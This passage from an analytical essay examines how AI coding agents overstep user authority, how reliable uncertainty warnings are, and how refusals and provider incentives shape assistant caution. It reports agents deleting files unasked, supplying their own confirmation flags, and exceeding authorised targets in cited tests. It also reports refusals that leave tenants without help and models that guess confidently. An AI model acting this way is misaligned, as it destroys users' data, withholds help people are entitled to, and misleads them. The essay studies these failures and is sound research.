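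Yao and colleagues also asked several agents to delete a note called "old draft". One coding agent and agents built with four of the kits deleted it without asking. The user had requested this deletion, so it did no harm, but no check would have stopped a mistaken deletion. When the tool required the setting "confirm=true", the model supplied it itself.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested how often agents do things nobody asked for, using harmless tasks that they could finish without exceeding their authority. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt said what the user had authorised, but overstepped in 17.1 per cent of cases when it didn't. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that the agent was responding to that statement rather than working out the limits from the task. Stating the limits evidently helps,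 but Crane lost his data despite his written rules.

According to the survey, OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing, overstepped much less than Claude Code and two similar products. But Yao and colleagues list OpenHands among the applications that don't require approval for outside tools by default, so it may not ask before using them.

*SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.5 per cent of harmless tasks, across 10,000 runs. By design, more of those runs used the kinds of task that caused the most trouble, so that figure is too high an estimate for ordinary work. Both tests date from May 2026, and newer models may behave better. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test in which the model's predecessor, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That test used difficult or impossible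 tasks, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra asks before a routine deletion.

### Warnings, refusals and hasty approvals

Warning users only about doubtful answers would be more useful than a general notice, but models don't yet reliably put these warnings on the right answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of those that didn't. A user who checked only the answers that expressed doubt would have missed three quarters of the errors.

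An assistant could base its warnings on the results of checks rather than on its own tone. If it tells a lawyer, "I could not find this case in the court database," it is reporting a definite search result, and the lawyer knows what to do next.

Requests for confirmation have a similar problem, because a user who approves harmless requests all day may not notice a dangerous one. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application asked before using any tool that its developer hadn't marked as safe. Of the pairings of an application with a destructive tool, 5.4 per cent would run without approval, down from 60.7 per cent. But applications would ask before using 82.6 per cent of the harmless tools that the researchers' screening had flagged, up from 32.5 per cent.

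*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists complaints that suggest this already happens. In one, the agent repeatedly deleted configuration files and the user approved each deletion without reading the request. In another, notifications asked for approval but left out the command. A user who is away from the computer can't make an informed choice from such a notification, however careful they are.

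These are individual reports, so they don't show how often people approve without reading. They do suggest that agents should ask for approval only before serious steps and tell the user what will be lost, for example "this deletes the live customer database and its backups". Where possible, a delay like Railway's is better still, because a user who approved a deletion in a hurry can change their mind once the data is missing.

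Refusals cause a different harm, mostly to people who can't afford a professional. Lou and Shin report that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. A tenant facing eviction may lose a valid defence if the assistant refuses to help.

If getting no answer costs the user S, the threshold becomes (L − S)/(L + B). If the tenant has the same B and L as the lawyer, and getting no answer costs the tenant $2,000, the assistant should answer at 78 per cent confidence instead of 98. That is even lower than the 83 per cent for a lawyer who checks, although the tenant is much less likely to catch an error. A low threshold can be right for people with no better source of help, but they will also get more wrong answers.

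Lou and Shin point out that these users are also more likely to cause errors, because they leave out facts that matter or start from mistaken ideas about the law. A question from the assistant may therefore help them more than an answer or a refusal. The assistant can also decline only part of a request. For example, it could explain how to respond to an eviction notice and ask what date is on it, but decline to name a precedent it can't find.

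### What providers gain from caution

Providers' contracts leave most of the loss with users, so their reasons to build these features are mainly commercial, such as doing well in published rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10 per cent of the weight in the firm's overall index, and a low hallucination rate another 5 per cent. With these weights, if a model gets half the questions right and never guesses, a guess would improve its score only if it were more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

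This partly adopts what Kalai and colleagues proposed. It covers one of the nine tests in the index, and another, weighted at 10 per cent, still counts only right answers. A model can also rank highly despite guessing often. GPT-5.5 led the index in April 2026 with a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra came second in November with 59 per cent.

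*Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, where progress has been uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92 per cent to 51 per cent with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. So a provider can reduce guessing without giving up knowledge. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than the model it replaced.

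It is unclear whether customers reward caution. Providers evidently think some do, since OpenAI advertised a low hallucination rate and an agent that stays within its authority. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits fewer hallucinations with part of Google's return to the top three laboratories, but that ranking does not measure sales. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. If ordinary customers share that preference, a provider whose assistant admits uncertainty could lose business.

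Professional buyers may be different because they have more to lose. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, helped Artificial Analysis revise a test of legal work so that a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Harvey would have little reason to do this if its customers didn't care about hallucinations.

For agents, the best evidence comes from the products' default settings. Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications to their sample, including Claude Code and Cursor, and relied on the companies' documentation of how they behave. Adding them lowered the share of application and tool combinations that don't require approval from 60.7 to 47.5 per cent, so the seven must require approval for more than 99 per cent of their own combinations. Companies that sell agents therefore seem willing to interrupt their customers,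 at least until the customer turns the requests off.

They may do so to avoid the kind of publicity that followed Crane's post. Complaints about subtler failures can also have an effect. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra from users who found that it misjudged what they wanted and often went beyond the task. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would prioritize making its next models "nice to work with". That could mean a model that asks before it acts, or just a more agreeable one.
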